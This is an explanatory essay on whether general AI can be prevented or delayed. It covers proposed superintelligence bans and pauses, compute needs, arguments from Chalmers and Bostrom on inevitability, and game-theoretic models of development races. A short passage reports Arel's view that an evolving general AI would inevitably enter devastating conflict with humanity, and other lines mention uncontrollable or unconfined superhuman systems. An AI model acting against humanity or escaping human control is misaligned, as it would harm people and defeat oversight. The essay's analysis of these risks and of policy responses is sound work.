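# Can the Development of General AI Be Prevented or Delayed, and Who Opposes It?

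## What preventing or delaying general AI would mean

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, at least as well as they do. Several companies are trying to build it. Some philosophers and researchers hold that someone will eventually succeed unless a global catastrophe stops technological progress. Others answer that societies have refused or delayed valuable technologies before and could do so again. The disagreement was mostly academic for a long time, but in September 2026 lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

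Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic and the other major AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time) signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei described the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and dated a drastic acceleration to roughly that summer.

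### Where general AI begins

There is no agreed test for whether a system counts as general AI. The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human tests to score machines on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The abilities come from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and each counts for 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is general AI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's results, though now dated, were uneven, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a system can be superb at most things and still fail, because this definition requires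 it to match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses a looser standard, a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. A definition based on intellectual work is closer to Hassabis's, and although "nearly all" leaves it vague about borderline cases, that is tolerable for most purposes.

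Sanders and Casar's official summary of the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would cover AI that merely matched people, so it would outlaw general AI too, despite the bill's title, and a strict regulator might apply it to systems already on sale. The October 2025 public statement against superintelligence, which thezvi reprinted and signed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, targets AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A company could therefore build general AI and stop there, complying with the statement but breaking the proposed law.

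### Four different aims

Preventing general AI means that nobody ever builds it, or at least not within any period people can plan for. Delaying it means only that somebody builds it later than they otherwise would have. People who call for "stopping AI" may want either, and the policies they propose have four different aims.

Permanent prevention is the most ambitious goal. A pause stops some defined AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar contains both. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently prohibit superintelligence but stop work on other advanced systems only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The October 2025 statement uses the word "prohibition", but it describes a pause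 because the ban could be lifted once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. If those conditions were never met, the pause would become permanent prevention.

Pauses also differ in what they stop. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a company halting either just its largest training runs or both those runs and small-scale research aimed at making models more capable. The second version would slow the company's progress much more, because developers use small experiments to find the improvements that go into the next big run.

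Pacing limits how fast capabilities improve without stopping development. Amodei's version, in the September essay, explicitly allows training and technical progress to continue, but requires companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Other regulation does not limit speed at all, but it is easily confused with pacing because the two are often proposed together. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three of them, risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set no limit on speed. The other two, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and pacing itself, do. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, separates the two kinds of regulation in its list of gaps in the law, which has entries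 for incident reporting and whistleblower protection and another headed "Power to stop".

An argument against permanent prevention may not apply to the other aims. If some country were certain to break any ban eventually, permanent prevention would be hopeless, but the conditional pause that Irving defends would not. If the company's pause did not lead others to pause, it would resume training, having lost some time.

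Pacing AI development is compatible with denying that it can be stopped. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the announcement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Some regulation doesn't slow development at all, such as a law that makes developers report accidents. Nobody can make the world forget an idea, which is a real difficulty for anyone hoping to suppress general AI forever, but not for such a law, because it presupposes that the models exist.

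Conversely, a reporting requirement is poor evidence that governments would shut down an industry, and a six-week delay at one company is poor evidence that every serious developer in the United States and China would hold back for ten years.

People who want to slow AI development also disagree, sometimes heatedly, about how much delay would be worth having. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. By that standard, an eighteen-month delay, which would be a success by Amodei's, would be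 close to a failure. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is needed, so he wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation for an international deal.

### From Butler to the bans

The idea of refusing thinking machines is older than the computer. In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines evolve through human selection much as animals do through natural selection, and that they would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world". He called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If anyone said this was impossible, he wrote, that only proved that the servitude had already begun. The tone is mock-solemn, with a passage on the courtship of steam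 engines, but Butler's serious point is that people can become too dependent on a technology to give it up before they have ever decided to keep it. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that the argument reappeared in Butler's novel *Erewhon* in 1872.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued for relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a line of research or a technology. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might all produce things that copy themselves. He thought defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons later built on. Joy acknowledged that this precedent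 would be hard to apply to the technologies he feared, because they were commercial from the start and because it is harder to check that parties are keeping an agreement when forbidden work resembles legitimate work.

Proposals since 2025 would ban only AI above a certain level of capability, whereas Butler wanted to destroy every machine and Joy wanted to close off parts of whole fields. The Sanders–Casar bill also covers AI below that level, but there it would impose a temporary pause and then require federal approval before deployment, rather than a ban. After the October 2025 statement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a British bill in September 2026 that would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government does not support it. The Sanders–Casar bill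 followed two weeks later and, according to Cappelletti, is unlikely to pass Congress.

### What goes into a frontier model

Joy believed the new dangers would need no large facilities or rare materials, and that "knowledge alone" would be enough. For frontier AI this has so far been wrong, which is the main reason a slowdown can even be discussed.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. In the first and usually longest stage of training, called pretraining, computers feed the model fragments of text, measure how badly it predicted the next fragment, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They work through the text in large batches, with one adjustment for each batch, until they have used trillions of fragments. Later stages train the model on tasks that people or programs can grade. Engineers count the computing power involved, or compute, in arithmetic operations,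 and a common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations for each number in the model and each fragment of text. Take a hypothetical model with one trillion numbers and 20 trillion fragments:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 9,500 years to finish a computation of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 such chips working together without interruption would take about five weeks.

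An AI developer needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. Few firms can make the best ones, and governments can restrict their sale. The chips also need data centres to house, power and cool them. These are big, slow to build and hard to hide, and a local council or an electricity company can delay one.

A developer also needs researchers, who can refuse the work or be reassigned by their company. Irving's plan moves them to safety research and to improving products. The developer needs money as well, most of it from investors who expect future sales. A law like the Sanders–Casar bill, which would make companies wait for approval before deploying a model, would threaten those sales and, indirectly, the funding.

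These limits would not all last equally long. As AI does more of the research, a shortage of human researchers slows progress less, and the outcome depends more on chips. Better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on compute would become less restrictive over the years. Joy's fear does fit the end of the process. Once training is over, the model is a file, and anyone who steals or downloads it can run it on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

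### What opponents are opposed to

Someone who says they are against AI may object to general AI itself, the speed of its development, the companies making it, or its side effects. Asking what would make the objection go away can help tell these apart.

A delay would not be enough for the actor Stephen Fry. In the Future of Life Institute's press release for the October 2025 statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he said there was "simply no need" to reach for superintelligence, since by definition people could neither understand nor control it. The 1,171 employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* build these systems and object to the speed of development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a halt. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil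 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) prominently quoted the complaint that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules. That complaint is about who makes the technology, and public ownership or strict supervision might satisfy it. A family fighting a data centre because of their electricity bill may have no opinion about general AI, and would perhaps accept the data centre if it were built in the next county.

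Opponents mix calls for delay with calls for prevention. In one short interview with Cappelletti, Sanders said that it takes no genius to say "slow it down" and then questioned whether anyone should want superintelligence at all. Polls can also blur the distinction. In a US survey that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 73% supported robust regulation of AI and 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, so the survey's wording deserves scrutiny. But even at face value, the 64% endorsed a condition, and some of them might welcome a superintelligence that met it.

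### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical arguments about inevitability can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. They are useful mostly for making those assumptions explicit. Mathematical models of competition can similarly be used to work out whether a developer's incentives would lead it to stop if its rivals did, but the result depends heavily on the gains and losses the modeller assumes. Unlike either, historical evidence can refute the claim that useful technologies are never refused, because one well-documented refusal is enough. It is harder to establish how often such refusals happen and whether AI resembles the technology that was refused.

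Technical analysis of chips and inspection helps show whether governments could enforce a halt if they wanted one. The best guide to whether they want one is the record of companies and governments, with more weight on actions that required some sacrifice than on announcements. Open letters from researchers show what some well-informed people fear, but the signatories chose themselves and may not be typical of their field. A poll with a good sample is representative of the public, but it is weak evidence of salience, meaning how much the issue matters to people when they vote or act. Somebody can tell a pollster that superintelligence should wait and never think about it again. Ballots, protests and lawsuits take time or money, so they are a separate and in some ways better test.

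## The argument that general AI will be built unless catastrophe intervenes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, worked out a careful version of the claim that general AI is coming. His real target was larger. He wanted to defend the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines until they leave people far behind, and he split the argument into steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong:

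1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Once that exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once that exists too, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive before too long unless defeaters prevent it. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these long periods to be conservative. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it by 2040.

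Only the first premise is about general AI, and matching an average human is, if anything, easier than doing nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

### The grounds for the first premise

Chalmers argues mainly from brain emulation. He holds that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws. He argues that people will before long be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. A working emulation would be AI, so he concludes that there will be AI unless something prevents it.

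Critics have attacked each of these steps. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no ordinary computer could reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle objects that an emulation might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He takes more seriously the possibility that the brain is partly driven by something nonphysical that nobody could copy. He thinks the evidence is against this but doesn't consider the question settled.

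Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that every intelligent observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion, so human existence may reveal little about how hard the process is. Chalmers discussed this objection in a second article, *The Singularity*, which replied to 26 commentaries on the first, and decided to rely mostly on the argument from emulation.

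AI companies instead used machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possibility. Their results now support his first premise better than any evidence from brains or evolution. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, so whether general AI can be built is no longer the most doubtful part of the argument.

The other two premises matter to anyone who would allow general AI but ban superintelligence, as the October 2025 statement would. Chalmers supports the second by pointing out that people can nearly always improve a computing product once they have made it. The third depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%,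 and so on, intelligence would level off about a fifth above where it began. But if Chalmers is right, general AI would lead to superintelligence within decades at most unless the ban prevented it.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It could be a disaster, such as a nuclear war that destroys the technology needed. It could also be disinclination, if most people turn against the project as it comes closer, or active prevention, if governments block it by "legal, financial, and military means". He also considers shortages of energy or money but thinks they are unlikely to get in the way for long.

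The argument depends heavily on this definition. Chalmers assumes that people will do a thing if they are able to, want to enough, and are in reasonably favourable circumstances. Given that assumption, "people will be able to build general AI" and "people will build general AI, absent defeaters" are almost the same claim. His evidence concerns ability. He deliberately leaves out of the argument whether people will want to build it and whether anyone will stop them.

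It therefore doesn't follow that general AI is inevitable unless there is a catastrophe, because other things could also prevent it. The conclusion follows only if people never permanently lose the wish to build general AI and every attempt to prevent it eventually fails. These conditions concern politics and motivation, and facts about how the brain works can't show that they hold.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, a category that includes disinclination and prevention. He writes that active prevention is "entirely possible", although it is "not obvious" that it could succeed indefinitely. He also accepts that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to show that no defeater will arise.

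He offers only a little support for this claim. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. This argument from competition depends on the assumption that rivals could not agree to stop together.

In his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers considers a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for an "AI Nanny", a smarter-than-human system that would stop anyone from building more such systems until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so somebody would probably have built a more capable ordinary system by the time the nanny was ready. This is a good objection to prevention that depends on winning a technical race, but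 it has much less force against a law that stops large training runs before the race reaches that point.

Elsewhere in the reply, Chalmers is less guarded and calls it "probably inevitable" that someone will produce an unconfined smarter-than-human system. The only reason he gives there is that technology progresses.

His prediction that AI will arrive within centuries also allows for a long delay. Even a ban that held for a hundred years, which would be an extraordinary political success, would be consistent with it.

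### The completion conjecture

Bostrom, also a philosopher, had already made a broader claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that funding and policy can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but that people will eventually obtain even the neglected ones, either indirectly or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

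This has some force for general AI. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, a university department may one day be able to afford a project that only a few companies can afford today, and a ban would then have to restrain many more people.

The conjecture assumes that technological development continues, and people could choose to end it even without a catastrophe. A ban on general AI alone wouldn't end it, since medicine, physics and most of computing would carry on, so the conjecture implies that such a ban will eventually fail. But the two sides disagree about whether a society can go on developing technology while refusing one particular technology. Bostrom says that the conjecture would be false if people could develop some important technology and never did. He also allows that someone might accept the general idea and still look for exceptions.

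He does give reasons to doubt that humanity could choose to stop. Enough people would have to turn against technological development to overcome its present momentum. Their decision would have to bind every country and every underground group, and last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. Whatever secured this agreement would also have to leave human life recognisably the same. Worldwide mind control, for example, might secure agreement but would itself transform the human condition.

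These demands are so heavy because Bostrom is asking what could keep humanity close to its present condition forever, which would also mean giving up radical biotechnology and nanotechnology. Delaying general AI for thirty years wouldn't require an agreement that lasts for millennia, but it would still be hard, because it would need enough public support and some way to bind every country that could build general AI.

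### How long a ban might last

Bostrom argues that if civilisations repeatedly collapse and recover, and each cycle brings some chance of breaking the pattern, the pattern is certain to break eventually unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. The same reasoning applies to a ban on general AI if the ban has some chance of failing each year.

Suppose that the major powers ban general AI, and that each year the ban has a 2% chance of failing, perhaps because a government withdraws or a secret project succeeds. If the risk never changes, the chance that the ban survives 50 years is

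0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. The chance that it survives 200 years is under 2%, and it keeps falling towards zero. A constant risk, however small, means that the ban fails in the end. The risk might change, however, and the results are very sensitive to how.

| Yearly risk that the ban fails | Chance it survives 50 years | Time by which half such bans have failed | Chance it never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
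| 2%, constant | 36% | 34 years | 0% |
| 0.5%, constant | 78% | 138 years | 0% |
| 2% at first, shrinking by 5% each year | 69% | never | 67% |
| 2% at first, growing by 5% each year | 1% | 20 years | 0% |

In the shrinking case, the risk is 2% in the first year, 1.9% in the second, about 1.8% in the third, and so on. Even over an infinite future, these risks add up to only 0.4 (0.02 ÷ 0.05), which leaves a chance of roughly 67% (e^(−0.4)) of escaping all of them. So general AI is certain to arrive eventually only if the yearly risk doesn't fall too quickly.

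A ban can be certain to fail eventually and still last so long that the certainty hardly matters. Suppose a ban's risk of failing is 2% in the first year, and in each later year is 2% divided by the number of that year, so 1% in the second year and about 0.67% in the third. The ban is mathematically certain to fail, because these risks add up to infinity, but they add up so slowly that half of all such bans would last for more than 600 trillion years.

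These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the yearly risk that a ban on general AI would fail. That risk might shrink as inspectors gained experience and investors moved their money elsewhere, or it might equally grow as better training methods and cheaper chips put general AI within reach of more people. A growing risk should worry supporters of a ban most. To avoid it, they would probably have to restrict research into more efficient training as well as the largest training runs, and small experiments are much harder to find than giant data centres.

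The results are much more encouraging for delay. At a constant 2% risk of failure a year, the average ban lasts 50 years. It has a 96% chance of lasting two years and an 82% chance of lasting ten. Amodei thinks two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. If a ban failed, general AI would still take time to build.

### The argument from precedent

Because the risk has not been measured, writers on both sides argue from precedent. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous general AI, from doing nothing to confining the machines or merging with them. They did not consider relinquishment viable. They wrote that nobody had ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology similar to general AI, and that they knew of no theoretical reason to think relinquishment would work in future.

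The words "for good" make this test impossible to pass, because history can show only that people have not yet taken up a technology again. One example discussed is Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and part of the reply is that Japan fought in the Second World War. Even if we take the example at face value, that reply is an objection to permanent prevention and leaves open a delay of generations.

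The "general, multi-use" nature of general AI is a more serious problem for supporters of a ban. Unlike a country that gives up a weapon, a country that gives up general AI also loses whatever it might do for medicine, science and business, so countries would always be tempted to cheat or withdraw. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that no clear line would separate safe from dangerous research. Both problems would raise the yearly risk of failure, especially for a ban that tried to cover all AI research.

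The survey was much more favorable to regulation. It noted that many technologies had successfully come under international regulation, and it considered an arms race over general AI one of the worst possible outcomes. Its broad idea of regulation included a proposed treaty under which states could temporarily prohibit research once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern, which most people would now call a pause. Citing the survey as evidence that nobody can stop AI overlooks that it kept this option open.

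Part of their pessimism about enforcement is also out of date. They reported that several writers thought general AI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme because it needed far less infrastructure, though they noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large, visible investments. Frontier training in 2026 uses huge data centres, so it is much more like the large, visible kind of project.

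### Belief in inevitability

Some writers simply state that general AI is inevitable. One was the AI researcher Itamar Arel, who wrote a chapter in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). In a response to the chapter, the computer scientist William Rapaport quotes Arel as holding that general AI "is inevitable" and might come from combining deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards. Arel held that if people allowed such a system to evolve, a devastating conflict with humanity would be inescapable.

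Rapaport disputed the conflict, pointing out that humans also try to maximise their own wellbeing and have found ways to limit the danger they pose to one another. He argued that a truly general AI would have to understand language, so people could hope to reason and negotiate with it. But he shared Arel's belief that general AI was inevitable, which he called a "faith". Their exchange is about what happens once general AI exists, so it does not help decide whether anyone could have stopped it. However, Arel's condition that people "allow" the system to evolve suggests that somebody would have a say.

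The journalist Garrison Lovely rejects the word "inevitable" in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025). He grants that nobody can rule out humanity eventually building general AI if it survives for many millennia. He objects that people who call it inevitable usually mean that it is imminent and that resistance is useless. Whether it comes in five years or a hundred matters a great deal, and he thinks people have far more control over the timing than its promoters admit.

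He points out that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had existed for more than a decade before anyone used it that way, because nobody knew that it was worth doing. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, since GPT-2 was based on the transformer, a design that dates only from 2017. Still, it shows that a field can leave a possibility unexplored for years without a disaster or a ban. But this lack of interest can easily end, and now that companies have seen what large models can do, they are unlikely to return to it.

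Lovely also asks why anyone who thinks general AI is inevitable would bother to convince others. He suspects that many of its promoters know the timing isn't settled and want to discourage opposition. That may well be true of some, but the argument is weak. Someone certain that a hurricane is coming has good reason to convince the neighbours, because they can still board up their windows.

In his blog post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe argues that past refusals of dangerous technologies prove that building general AI is a choice, not an inevitability. He acknowledges that compliance would probably be much harder to check for AI, that the economic and military incentives may be far larger, and that many of the successful agreements date from roughly 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good period for cooperation. He doesn't think a pause on all frontier development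 is feasible yet, or quite warranted, and would prefer governments to agree in advance on the warning signs that would trigger one. He admits that he leaves open how to keep enough developers from racing ahead anyway.

Sharpe tells people who say that coordination is impossible that "Assuming impossibility is self-fulfilling." He gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible. Officials who think a ban will fail will not pay for inspectors or push for a treaty, and a ban without inspectors probably will fail. Their pessimism raises the yearly risk. An engineer who is sure that somebody else will build general AI can likewise conclude that quitting would change nothing.

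The effect has limits. People who think they cannot stop a technology may still try to slow it, as Amodei has. People can also resist general AI because they believe it is close, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have done. And even if governments were confident that a treaty could work, they would still need a way to find hidden data centres.

A president or chief executive who is convinced that someone will build general AI regardless has a reason to try to build it first, and so may help bring it about. A bystander with the same belief has almost no effect on whether it is built.

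## Why competitors keep going, and when a joint halt could hold

Some people in charge of building general AI say they would like to slow down but can't do it alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and examines why such an agreement is so hard. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly complained of "intense competitive pressure", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

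Competitors reason that a developer that stops alone loses customers, researchers and investors to the companies that carry on. It gets very little in return, because somebody else builds the dangerous system anyway, perhaps a few months later and with less care. Governments can reason the same way about military power. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but whether rivals could stop together depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement.

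### The money at stake

AI companies receive nearly 87% of all venture capital and account for roughly half of new investment-grade bonds, according to Fortune (2026). In April, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI-linked companies made up about 45% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about 25% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (investingLive, *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration*, 2026). In July, Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40% and reported that a third of American wealth depended on those shares.

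A company that has raised money by promising better models can't easily tell its investors that it will stop making them. A government that ordered a halt would hurt millions of people with pensions and savings. These figures overstate what a halt would destroy, though. "AI-linked" companies include chip makers, cloud providers and large platforms that also sell other things, and developers could keep selling their existing models.

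An agreement among rivals would solve only part of this problem. If every developer paused, none would lose customers to the others, but their investors would still lose the growth they had paid for.

### A game with two players

Suppose two developers each decide once whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's choice. If both pause, each gets 3, in arbitrary units that cover everything it cares about. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend heavily and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

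| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

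The game so far leaves out the danger that makes people want a pause. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that lowers each player's payoff by 20, whoever caused it. Each player's expected payoff then falls by 20q in every outcome except the joint pause.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −20q, 4 − 20q |
| **A races** | 4 − 20q, −20q | 1 − 20q, 1 − 20q |

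If B pauses, A now does better by racing only if 4 − 20q is more than 3, which requires q to be below 5%. At a risk of 10%, a lone racer gets 2, so A has no reason to break a pause that B is keeping. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, because A faces the danger either way and would also lose the race by pausing. Joint pause and joint racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare.

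It is easy to work out how much trust a pause needs. Leaving the catastrophe aside, racing always brings a player 1 more than pausing. Pausing avoids the expected loss of 20q, but only if the other player pauses too. If A thinks that B will pause with probability p, A should pause when

20q × p > 1

If the risk is 10%, A has to be more than 50% confident that B will pause. If the risk is 25%, A needs only 20% confidence, and if the risk is just above 5%, A has to be almost certain.

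Verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, raises p. But a government that puts the risk at 2% would race even if inspectors proved that its rival had stopped. Better evidence of danger raises q, but two governments that are fully aware of the danger will still race if each is sure that the other is cheating.

The money invested in AI makes a pause harder. If a halt crashed the stock market and reduced the value of a joint pause from 3 to 2, the pause would be stable only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 10%. A treaty that shared the benefits of AI would make a pause easier. If it reduced the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, a joint pause would be stable even with no risk of catastrophe.

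The numbers are invented, and real races have more than two players. Suppose that one defector is enough to cause the danger, and that each rival has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others. The chance that nobody cheats is 90% with one rival but 48% with seven, which is slightly too low to justify pausing at a risk of 10%.

The game also assumes that both players know the payoffs. A real developer might secretly be much closer to general AI than its rivals think, and so have more to gain by cheating. The players might also face different risks, or disagree about how large the risk is. If A thinks the risk is 10% and B thinks it is 2%, B will race, and if A knows this, A will race too.

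### How rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of how careful developers will be in a race to build a powerful AI, assuming that one of them will succeed. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

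The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where capability varies between 0 and 1, so dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability.

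| Teams and enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more enmity between them. Surprisingly, information also adds danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether it needs to. But when enmity is low, the race can be safer if everyone knows every team's capability than if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

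This doesn't necessarily count against verification, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model haven't promised each other anything and choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish cheating. Inspectors would need to find out whether a rival was keeping an agreement, not how good its researchers were, though in practice they would probably learn some of both. The model can't show whether the teams would stop together, because they can choose only how careful to be.

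### Whether holding back makes anyone safer

Later models look at whether rivals could hold back together. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each choose between a careful and an accelerated programme. One of them is certain to build general AI, so their model is closer to pacing than to a pause. The first country to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A careful country facing an accelerating one finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half, and any acceleration costs both countries c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

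(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country wins a quarter of the time. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 2, so mutual care is stable if the shared cost is more than 2.

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until general AI arrives, and each can punish the other for accelerating by accelerating from then on. This threat works well if general AI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries are better off in the meantime when both are careful than when both accelerate. It works badly when general AI is close, because there may be no later round in which to punish, so rivals have a reason to agree early.

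*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) starts with a race already under way and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In the second table above, if B is racing, A loses 20q whether it races or pauses, so the catastrophe cancels out of A's decision however terrible it is. Tan argues that a worse catastrophe widens what he calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational players deploy general AI even though they expect to be worse off. Smaller disasters along the way wouldn't stop them, because the winner would still take nearly everything. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize. The cancellation is correct given his assumptions, but he assumes the rival is racing, so his result can't show that two rivals who can still make an agreement would break it.

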